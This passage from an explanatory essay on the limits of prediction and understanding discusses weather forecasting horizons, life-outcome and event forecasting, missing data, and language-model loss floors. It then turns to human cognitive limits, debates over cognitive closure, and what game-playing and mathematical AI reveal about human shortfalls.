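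Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran forecasts from 732 start times in 2020 and compared each with a reconstruction of the weather that followed. They calculated how each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeated this hundreds of times. The final adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

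Adjusting the starting conditions reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the conditions to fit the following 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts were useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, and measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33. Nobody could have made them at the time, because the adjustments depend on later weather. But Vonich and Hakim argued that if some starting state leads to a good forecast a month ahead, the atmosphere is probably at least that predictable at large scales.

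One objection is that machine-learning models may not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors, which sets the limit in Lorenz's argument. Selz and Craig tested this by shrinking the starting uncertainty to a thousandth of its usual size. In a detailed physics-based model, the energy of the differences between forecasts then grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly around storms and heavy rain. None of the six AI models they tested, including GraphCast, reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth, while in others the growth came from numerical noise. In two of the latter, it vanished when the models ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

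In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With one-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, somewhat as they do in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. They also trained models to run the weather backwards, and one was accurate for 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based equations fail almost at once when run backwards, because friction and mixing erase traces of earlier states. The AI models had learned a smoother, more predictable atmosphere than the real one.

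This explains why results from an AI model might suggest that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. It doesn't fully account for Vonich and Hakim's result, because they compared their forecasts with real weather rather than with another run of the same model. The greater difficulty with their result is that they tuned each forecast's starting conditions to the weather it was supposed to predict, so the changes could have been cancelling out GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

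Vonich and Hakim's own follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), adds to this doubt. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself separately for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. In another test, they kept a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The improvement in GraphCast from the starting conditions alone then dropped from 79% to 31%. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

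The best estimate of the limit therefore remains about two weeks, but it comes from simulations and has not been proven. To overturn it, someone would have to find equally good starting conditions without looking at the later weather. If the limit is right, a perfect forecaster could predict less than a week beyond Pangu-Weather's nine days.

The horizon is also an average. To judge how predictable a given week is, forecasters run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If the results stay close together, the weather that week is unusually predictable. Slow changes over large areas are partly predictable beyond the horizon, though nobody can forecast a particular storm two months ahead. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes an AI model trained to forecast only these slow changes. It matched the leading physics-based system overall and beat it on several measures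 five to six weeks ahead.

### Human lives

No equations of motion describe a human life, so nobody can calculate a horizon for it. Researchers have instead measured how well people can predict lives from a large body of data. The contest to predict teenagers' school grades was part of the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used a study of more than 4,000 American families with a child born around 2000. Besides grades, teams predicted the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family would be evicted, and whether the main caregiver would lose a job or take job training. The organisers scored the entries against some answers they had kept secret.

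The best predictions from the 160 teams explained about 20% of the variation in hardship and grades, but only about 5% for each of the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs, including the mother's education and an earlier measure of the same outcome. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the team's method.

If many different methods fail on the same families, the lack of a better method is probably not the main problem. A better method could still help, because all the teams learned from the same small set of examples and may have missed the same patterns. Lundberg and colleagues also point to gaps in the data. Some events came too late for the surveys, as with the boy who played video games during his online classes. The surveys also left out some things and measured others badly, which better questions could help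 fix.

Even complete knowledge of the relevant facts may improve a prediction only slightly. Suppose a machine tosses 100 fair coins and then makes one more toss, in which the chance of heads equals the share of heads among the 100. Someone who has counted the heads knows the exact odds, and no one could know more before the last toss. But the share is usually close to half, so this person guesses the last toss correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who hasn't counted. Eviction or job loss could be similarly hard to predict if it depends on many small accidents.

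### World events

*Superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, provide a human standard for predictions about politics, economics and war. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. It uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

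In October 2025 the institute scored superforecasters at 0.081 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. A straight-line projection suggested that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a margin of error of more than a year. The best models are now far more capable than GPT-4.5, so its score probably understates what AI can do.

Neither score shows how much better a forecaster could get. If an event has a 30% chance given everything anyone could know, even a perfect forecaster will average 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, on such questions. A score of 0.081 is about what someone would get by always saying 9% or 91% and being right about the odds. Those might be the best possible odds, or a better forecaster might correctly say 2% or 98%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have little room to improve on trained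 people at forecasting. If AI clearly beat superforecasters who had the same information, that would show the human score wasn't the best possible, but a tie wouldn't settle whether it was.

### Missing data

Some uncertainty remains even about the past and present, however much data people collect. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss *identification problems*, which do not shrink as a sample grows. Suppose that 60% of the people surveyed answer, and half of those support a new law. Total support could then range from 30%, if none of the people who didn't answer support it, to 70%, if all of them do. Surveying a million more people with the same response rate does not narrow the range. Dominitz and Manski note that recent American election polls often have response rates below 2%, at which the range runs from almost 0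 to almost 100%.

Pollsters narrow the range by making assumptions. If they assume that support among people who didn't reply is within ten percentage points of support among those who did, total support is between 46% and 54%. If they assume the two groups are alike, it is 50%. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that are harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Using a computer to fill in the missing answers also requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

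The same problem affects decisions about treatments, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who had taken a different drug. Suppose half of a group of patients chose drug A and 60% of them recovered, while the other half chose drug B and 50% recovered. If everyone had taken A, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 80%, because there is no data on how the B patients would have done on A. For B the range is 25% to 75%. The patients who chose A may also have been healthier to begin with, so it is impossible to tell from these data which drug is better.

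Under decision theory, a doctor should reject any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Here that rule eliminates neither drug, since each is better in some of the situations that fit the data. A doctor using a cautious rule could choose a different drug from one using an optimistic rule, and no single rule is best in every situation. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning will handle this better than people do, and they worry that its usual ways of filling in missing data may do more harm than good.

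Missing data set an information limit, so even a superintelligence could not narrow these ranges using the same data and no further assumptions. Intelligence can still help people find the information that would remove this limit. A better reasoner might think of a different source of data, such as a randomised trial, or use knowledge of biology to show that some of the possibilities are very unlikely.

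### The loss floor for text

Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its *loss* on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. The average loss cannot reach zero for ordinary writing, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. The lowest average loss any predictor could achieve is called the *irreducible error* of the text.

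In 2022 researchers at DeepMind tried to estimate this floor from a trend. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted their losses with the formula

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it learned from. The second term shrinks as models get larger, and the third shrinks as they get more data. An infinitely large model with infinite data would still have a loss of 1.69, which means it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens. For Chinchilla, the team's main model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two shrinking terms add up to only about 0.25, so on this estimate most of its loss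 was irreducible.

The estimate of the floor was fragile. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the data from a chart in the original paper, refitted the formula and got a floor of about 1.82. This small change in the floor cuts Chinchilla's distance from it by more than a third, to about 0.16. Both estimates also extend the curve far beyond any model the Chinchilla team had trained.

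The main problem is that the formula describes one way of building and training models, and a better fit would not change that. Suppose the loss falls from 2.4 to 2.0, then to 1.8, then to 1.7. Each drop is half the one before, so the trend points to a floor of 1.6. If a better training method then lowers the loss to 1.5, the floor of 1.6 was a limit of the old method, not of the text.

Recent figures suggest that something like this can happen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) records how well its models predicted the company's own code, which they had not seen in training. (*Perplexity* expresses loss as a number of equally likely tokens.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026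 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

These figures show that a curve fitted to several years of progress can badly underestimate what comes next, as happened with matrix multiplication. They don't show whether the 2022 estimate was too high, because code and ordinary text have different floors. Text must still have a floor, which cannot be higher than the lowest average loss a model has achieved on the same kind of text. We don't know how much lower it is.

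## Are there things that human minds cannot understand?

The limits of logic, physics and chance apply to every reasoner. People rarely get near them, because the limits of their own brains usually stop them first. Some of the brain's limits are easy to measure, such as how fast a person can read. It is much harder to say whether there are truths that no human could understand, even with unlimited time.

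### How much a person can take in

The brain uses about 20% of the energy a person burns at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, or roughly 20 watts. Physics would allow far more computing with this much power. At body temperature, 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at Landauer's minimum energy per bit. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate by Bostrom that the brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would be using nearly 70,000 times the minimum energy.

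People can also keep very few things in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that *working memory*, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, has room for about seven items, give or take two. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) notes that experts and beginners differ in how much they pack into each item. Experience makes the items bigger, so a chess master can remember several pieces as a single familiar formation.

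Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A fast typist presses ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Random letters would carry more information each, but typists type them much more slowly. In one record-breaking blindfolded solution of a Rubik's cube, the solver took 5.5 seconds to study which of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements the cube was in, a rate of 12 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits per second. The tasks they survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of 0s and 1s to as many as 50 for recognising objects at a glance.

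These figures count only what affects the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the rate. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk.

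At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits in a hundred years, or less than 4 gigabytes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its language model V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bits, more than 4,000 times what the sleepless person would take in. A more realistic reader, who finishes two 100,000-word books a week for 70 years, would read 7,280 books. The model learned from about 34,000 times as much text.

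Reading time is a resource limit. It need not stop anyone from understanding a particular subject, since that doesn't require reading everything. But it makes connections easy to miss, because if two papers together solve a problem, someone has to come across both to see the solution.

It is unclear why people are so slow. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, transmits roughly 10 bits per second, the same as a whole person. Yet the brain has over 85 billion neurons, according to Caltech. A common explanation is that neurons are noisy, so the brain has to average over many of them. Zheng and Meister doubt this, because a single fibre of the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a thousandth of a second.

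People think much more slowly than their senses take in information, and Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to people following only one line of thought at a time. The eye sends a million signals in parallel, but even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest this limit arose because the earliest brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can go only one way at a time. This is a plausible origin, but it doesn't explain what in today's brain keeps people to one line of thought.

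### Would a bigger or faster brain work better?

A larger brain has room for more neurons, but they are further apart, so signals take longer to cross it. Thicker *axons*, the fibres that carry the signals, would help, but Scientific American reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40% faster. In most mammals, neurons also get larger as the brain does. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Primates largely avoid this problem because their neurons stay small, and the human brain weighs only 1.4 kilograms.

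Making neurons even smaller causes a different problem. A neuron fires when tiny valves in its surface, called ion channels, let charged atoms through. Heat makes these valves open at random. A thick axon has so many valves that one accidental opening hardly matters, but in a very thin axon it can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Stiffer valves would open by accident less often but would take more energy to operate.

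Simon Laughlin, a Cambridge neuroscientist who worked on these calculations, expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit on brain function. The trade-offs are limits of the reasoner, because they apply to brains made of neurons. Evolution can only modify neurons, but an engineer can start again with different materials. The trade-offs also don't show that the human brain is already the best possible one made of neurons.

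### What separates people from other animals?

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human intelligence differs from that of other animals mainly because human brains can store more information and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning in a given time. Many other theories attribute human intelligence to one special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds.

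Cantlon and Piantadosi find that other animals partly succeed at almost every supposedly human task and are slower than people even at simple ones. If people had only one special ability, animals should fail at tasks that need it and do about as well as people at everything else. In one experiment, animals had to learn to choose the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 attempts to get 90% right, and monkeys took 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. In a similar experiment, children aged three to five needed about 200.

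A difference in quantity can still change what a mind can learn. Take the sequence *abbabbabb*. Someone who can hold all nine letters in mind can shorten it to "*abb* three times" and predict what comes next, but someone who can hold only three sees *abb*, which contains nothing to shorten. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule behind a sequence. The model could find rules shorter than the data only if it held more than four or five items. With less memory, even an ideal learner would discover little structure in the world.

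Human adults have the same difficulty with longer patterns. Few people can follow the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", although it is grammatical. With a pencil, people can work out that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that some patterns are too long or complex for people to comprehend. This example suggests that their conclusion is true of unaided people, but less obviously true of people with tools.

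The comparisons between species are not entirely fair. An animal learns a task by trial and error for food, while a child may already know from other games what an experimenter wants. The gap also varies by task. After a year of practice, chimpanzees scored within the human range at remembering where five numerals had flashed on a screen. But people do so much better on so many simple tasks that quantity probably explains a good part of the difference.

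### The argument for cognitive closure

If dogs cannot understand electrons, perhaps there are things people cannot understand either. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which people can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. He considers it a truism of biology that human understanding has limits, because the brain, like any other organ, has particular abilities. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection would not have favored more brainpower than survival required, since the energy spent on understanding the universe as a whole would have been wasted.

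*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) calls people who argue this way "mysterians" and counts the philosopher Jerry Fodor among them, although his argument doesn't depend on evolution. Fodor held that any finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts which thoughts it can have, so there must be thoughts people cannot think. If he is right, the same is true of every other finite mind. But having a built-in structure doesn't by itself show that there are thoughts a mind cannot have. A laptop also has a fixed structure, and it can run any program given enough time and memory.

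In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could talk and reason, but some truths would be beyond them, and those truths would exist even if nobody more intelligent were around to know them. Nagel thought ordinary adults could be in the same position. The example is a strong argument against the view that what people cannot conceive cannot exist, but it doesn't show that there are truths adults cannot understand.

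The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. He argued that a monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it cannot understand the question, whereas people can ask about consciousness and free will. Uriah Kriegel made a similar objection in *The New Mysterianism and the Thesis of Cognitive Closure* (2003), and argued that anyone who understands a problem must be able to understand what would count as a solution. Erhan Demircioglu defended the comparison and rejected Kriegel's argument in *Human Cognitive Closure and Mysterianism* (2017).

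Being able to ask a question seems to be weak evidence of being able to understand the answer. A bright nine-year-old can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. The child may even know that the answer would have to be a proof, and still be unable to follow the actual proof. So Dennett and Kriegel have found a real difference between people and monkeys, but there may still be questions that people can understand without being able to understand the answers.

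The comparison with animals also gives some support to the other side. Apes usually fail at tasks that require comparing one relation with another, such as seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. But Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees can succeed at these tasks after learning symbols for "same" and "different". An observer who had tested only untrained chimpanzees might have concluded that chimpanzees cannot understand such relations, rather than that they lacked symbols for them.

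### McGinn on consciousness

The usual definition of cognitive closure comes from the British philosopher Colin McGinn, who in 1989 defined it in terms of the concepts a mind can form. Vlerick and Boudry stress in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that the obstacle to understanding must lie in the mind itself. People cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could a more intelligent alien in the same place, so this is a limit on information rather than a case of cognitive closure.

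McGinn thinks consciousness is a case of closure. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience. Call this property *P*.
2. People could form a concept of *P* only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain from outside.
3. Examining one's own experience reveals pains, colours and thoughts, but not how the brain produces them.
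4. Studying the brain reveals things with a size, a shape and a position. Pain doesn't seem to have any of these, so nothing that people can observe in the brain explains it.
5. Scientists also infer things they cannot observe, such as atoms. But they introduce only what they need to explain their observations, and further physical facts are enough to explain observations of the brain. Inference therefore never leads to *P*.
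6. So people cannot form a concept of *P*.

McGinn's argument resembles du Bois-Reymond's argument about the toothache, but du Bois-Reymond was claiming a limit of the domain. McGinn thinks a natural explanation exists, so he places the limit in the human reasoner.

Step 5 is the easiest to doubt. Scientists can study brains and experience together by recording what people say they feel while measuring their brain activity, and they can then look for something that explains both. McGinn would have to show that no concept formed in this way could connect the two, and the failure of each method on its own doesn't establish that.

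McGinn later proposed a more general reason for closure. He conjectured that people understand things by breaking them into simple parts and finding laws for how the parts combine. This works for chemistry, where atoms make up molecules, but he thinks conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this sense. If both claims are right, brain research will never make consciousness intelligible to people. But the first claim is a guess about all human understanding, and the second assumes much of what is in dispute.

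### Having a theory without finding it intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing two meanings of "understand". Someone may fail to understand something because they cannot produce a true theory of it, or because they have the true theory but cannot get an intuitive feel for it. McGinn concludes that people cannot find the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is mostly about feelings of bewilderment, such as how the head "spins in theoretical disarray" when people think about it.

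Being able to picture what a theory describes doesn't make the theory accurate, and isn't necessary for it to be accurate. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun circles the Earth, was easy to picture and false. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two places at once. Perhaps nobody can picture this, yet physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. People can work out how many corners it has without being able to imagine it. Each new dimension doubles the number of corners, from 4 for a square to 8 for a cube, so a tesseract has 16.

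Finding an idea bewildering is therefore poor evidence that human minds cannot understand it. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument fails to show that some things are beyond human understanding. They do not claim to have shown that people can understand everything.

A mysterian could reply that people want more than prediction from an explanation of consciousness. A complete table of brain states and the experiences that go with them would predict every toothache, but it would not answer du Bois-Reymond's question of why anything should hurt. Vlerick and Boudry also require a theory to connect the facts into a coherent whole, which a table does not do. But people could have such a theory and still feel that something is missing. It is hard to tell whether that feeling would come from a gap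 in the theory or from a human inability to find the theory satisfying.

### Tools and collaborators

Most arguments for closure are about one brain working alone. Boudry and colleagues point out that people cannot see X-rays but can photograph them. Similarly, writing extends memory, and no scientist could model the climate without mathematics and computers. People also divide the work. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community as a whole does.

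Boudry and colleagues argue that people can keep inventing such aids and combining them in new ways, with no fixed end. They therefore ask mysterians to show that no possible combination would help with a supposed mystery. If there is a limit, they expect progress to slow as costs rise, rather than to stop at a wall. (Longer training for researchers may be one such cost.)

That is a good reason not to declare a subject beyond human understanding, but an endless supply of tools might still leave some things out of reach, just as the endless list of even numbers never includes an odd one. Tools also depend on the minds that use them; a dog, for example, can't use a notebook to work things out. The success of human tools so far therefore doesn't guarantee that they can make up for every weakness of the human brain.

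Working together also has a drawback. Parts of a single brain exchange information through millions of fibres at once, while two colleagues rely on speech, which Zheng and Meister estimate carries about 13 bits per second. A team can easily divide a task that splits into separate pieces. But if understanding something means seeing how thousands of pieces affect one another at the same time, each member may know a piece while nobody sees the whole. The team could still write down a correct theory and test it, so it would have the kind of access that Boudry and colleagues care about most.

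### Could a person with pencil and paper understand anything?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch gives a more general argument against closure. He calls people *universal explainers*, meaning they can in principle create and understand any explanation that any other being could. One way to set out his reasoning is as follows.

1. Suppose that an alien understands something that people do not. Its brain is a physical object.
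2. A computer with universality can, given enough time and memory, imitate any physical object as accurately as one likes.
3. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out every step that such a computer performs.
4. So a person can work out anything the alien could work out, and the only differences between them are in speed and memory.

Nobody has proved step 2. It fits known physics, but it would be false if some minds could do what no machine can, and Gödel's disjunction doesn't rule that out. Most scientists would accept it as a working assumption, and it is hard to deny that a person can follow rules on paper.

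The four steps have an implausible consequence. The rules of a small universal machine fit on an index card, and a careful eight-year-old could follow them. If that were enough for understanding, the child could understand quantum mechanics by manipulating symbols without learning what any of them meant. A cheap pocket computer is also universal, apart from its finite memory, and it doesn't understand anything.

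John Searle made this objection famous in 1980, in an argument about whether computers can think. He imagined sitting in a room and following a rule book to reply to messages in Chinese. His replies might be perfect, though he wouldn't understand a word. A popular answer is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if so, this doesn't help Deutsch, because the question was whether the person could understand. Someone who simulated the alien's brain on paper would have created another mind, and might still have no idea what it was thinking.

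The simulated alien could try to teach, however. The person could keep asking it for an easier version, an example or a missing step. This would work only if the explanation could be broken into pieces small enough for human working memory. Proofs can be, since each step follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. A patient reader with enough time could therefore check a proof of any length and know that the theorem is true. But the reader might check every step and still not see why the whole proof works, just as someone can follow directions through a strange city without learning its layout.

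Deutsch's argument also allows unlimited time, which nobody has. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Each parameter used requires about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly 10¹¹ sums. A person doing these by hand, at one every ten seconds without a break, would need about 31,000 years to produce a single token and about a billion years to produce an answer of 32,000 tokens. Writing out the parameters, at a thousand to a page, would fill 1.6 billion pages.

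If everyone on Earth shared the sums with perfect coordination, they could produce a token about every two minutes. Using a computer turns a hopeless task into an ordinary one, but the person then only reads the result and no longer carries out the steps. Universality guarantees that people with enough resources can obtain any answer a computer could work out, but not that they can understand it.

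Deutsch could reply that understanding is a kind of computation, so a person who lacks the memory for some idea could add more, perhaps inside the brain. That may well be possible, but whether the result would still be a human mind is a matter of convention, just like whether the paper someone reasons with counts as part of the reasoner. On this view, closure is not permanent for people who are willing to change their brains, though it could still be permanent for the brains people have now.

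### Which human limits are differences in kind?

At 10 bits per second, a person can take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits in a hundred years, so nobody can take in all of a truth whose shortest possible statement is longer than that. Such truths exist. Zheng and Meister estimate that describing the strength of every connection in a human brain could take up to 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. Reading it all at 10 bits per second would take about 1.6 million years, so nobody will ever know every detail of their own brain.

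This is a difference of speed and size, because a faster reader with a longer life could finish the list. It also matters less than it seems to, because people usually understand things by finding a short description that accounts for the details, rather than by memorising them all. Newton's laws do this for the orbits of planets. The limit would be serious only if some important subject had no short description, because a person could then understand only a fragment of it. Parts of biology might be like this, although biologists have repeatedly found simple mechanisms in complicated systems.

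Limits on memory for facts, speed of calculation and how many things a person can think about at once are also matters of degree. Writing, computers and colleagues already make up for much of these limits. Limits of this sort could explain most of the everyday gap between what people can do and what the domain allows.

Working memory is the best candidate for a difference in kind. In Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, a learner with room for three items fails to find many of the patterns that a learner with room for nine finds, rather than just finding them more slowly. A mind that could hold a thousand items might notice patterns that people would never think to look for. Paper can store the items, but a person can still consider only a few of them together. A computer can search for a pattern only if someone or something has told it what kind to look for or how to learn that.

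Even then, people might be able to understand the pattern if someone showed it to them. Finding an idea is often much harder than following it, and chess players have learned ideas from machines that they had not found on their own. The difference in kind would be complete only if people still could not understand the finished explanation with as much teaching as they wanted and every available tool. No one has identified such an explanation. Until recently, people also had no way to look for one, because they had nobody more knowledgeable to compare themselves with.

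## Where machines have passed people, what had held people back?

Computer programs now beat everyone at several board games, and in 2026 AI models solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Each of these successes proves that the best human result was not the best possible. People can study the machine's answer to find out why they missed it. The answer may depend on something they cannot grasp, or they may be able to understand it but not have found it.

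### Checkers and Othello

A board game without chance or hidden information has an exact limit on skill, which is perfect play. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They first calculated the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Then they searched forward from the start until they had shown that either player can always avoid losing. They could skip most of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions because a player needs only one good reply to each move.

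The best human player, the American mathematician Marion Tinsley, had already come close to this ceiling. He lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Two of those losses were to Schaeffer's program Chinook in a 1992 match, in which Tinsley also won four games and drew 33. A perfect opponent might have exploited other mistakes, but he could hardly have improved his results against people.

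Othello is also a draw with perfect play, as Hiroki Takizawa showed in *Othello is Solved* (2023). But in 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none. Perfect play would have earned him at least a draw each time, so Murakami must have made at least one losing mistake in every game. One reason may be that a single Othello move can flip a dozen discs, which makes it hard to picture the board several moves ahead.

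### How close are chess and Go programs to perfect play?

Nobody has solved chess, which has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions, or Go, which has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. Players of both games have *Elo ratings*, which measure strength from results. Someone rated *D* points below an opponent should score an average of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The highest rating any person has reached in chess is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. In 2025 the strongest program, Stockfish, stood at about 3,650 on a list of engines that play one another. If the two scales matched, Carlsen at his best would score about one point in a hundred games, for example with two draws and 98 losses.

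In 2017, the AI company DeepMind rated its Go program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. The best professional, Shin Jinseo, has a rating of around 3,850 on a roughly comparable scale. Newer programs such as KataGo are even stronger, but their ratings come from games against other programs, so they are hard to compare with human ratings.

Chess programs now mostly draw with each other. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues had DeepMind's AlphaZero play itself. About 88% of games were draws at one second per move, and about 98% at one minute per move. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore start games from unbalanced positions to give one side a real chance of winning.

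We would expect this if chess is a draw and the best engines rarely make a losing mistake. If a perfect player beat Stockfish in one game out of ten and drew the rest, its rating would be only 35 points higher. But nobody knows how often a perfect player would win. Two copies of a program share the same blind spots, so they can draw even when one makes a mistake that a different opponent would exploit.

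Go programs are not perfect. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games. Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surround the KataGo stones around that group. KataGo often failed to detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 out of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. In 2024 the researchers found that programs trained to resist the attack still lost to new versions of it.

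KataGo would normally beat Pelrine easily, so his wins against it show that a machine can be far better than people overall and still be worse at judging certain positions. They also show that Go programs can still improve, though not by how much.

### Can people learn what the programs know?

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the team used the Go program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one KataGo would have chosen. A smaller difference meant a better move. The quality of human moves changed little for decades, then rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves were better than earlier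 new moves had been.

Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings, and KataGo may rate moves more highly when they resemble its own. But the professionals of 2021 had the same kind of brain as those of 2015, so brains alone cannot explain why the earlier players missed the better moves.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tested learning more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The team looked for patterns in these numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was unusual in human games and a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples.

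Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same patterns. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The study was small and had no comparison group. It also left out any pattern that the weaker program could not learn, so it can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero learned.

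Both studies suggest that people could understand some of the moves but had not found them. That can't be the whole explanation, because players have trained with engines for years and still lose to them. A program can examine millions of positions before each move, while a grandmaster follows one line at a time. Most of the remaining gap in chess therefore probably comes from human limits on speed and memory.

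### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics has no perfect score, because there are always more problems to solve. But open problems are a clear test of whether a machine has done something people had not.

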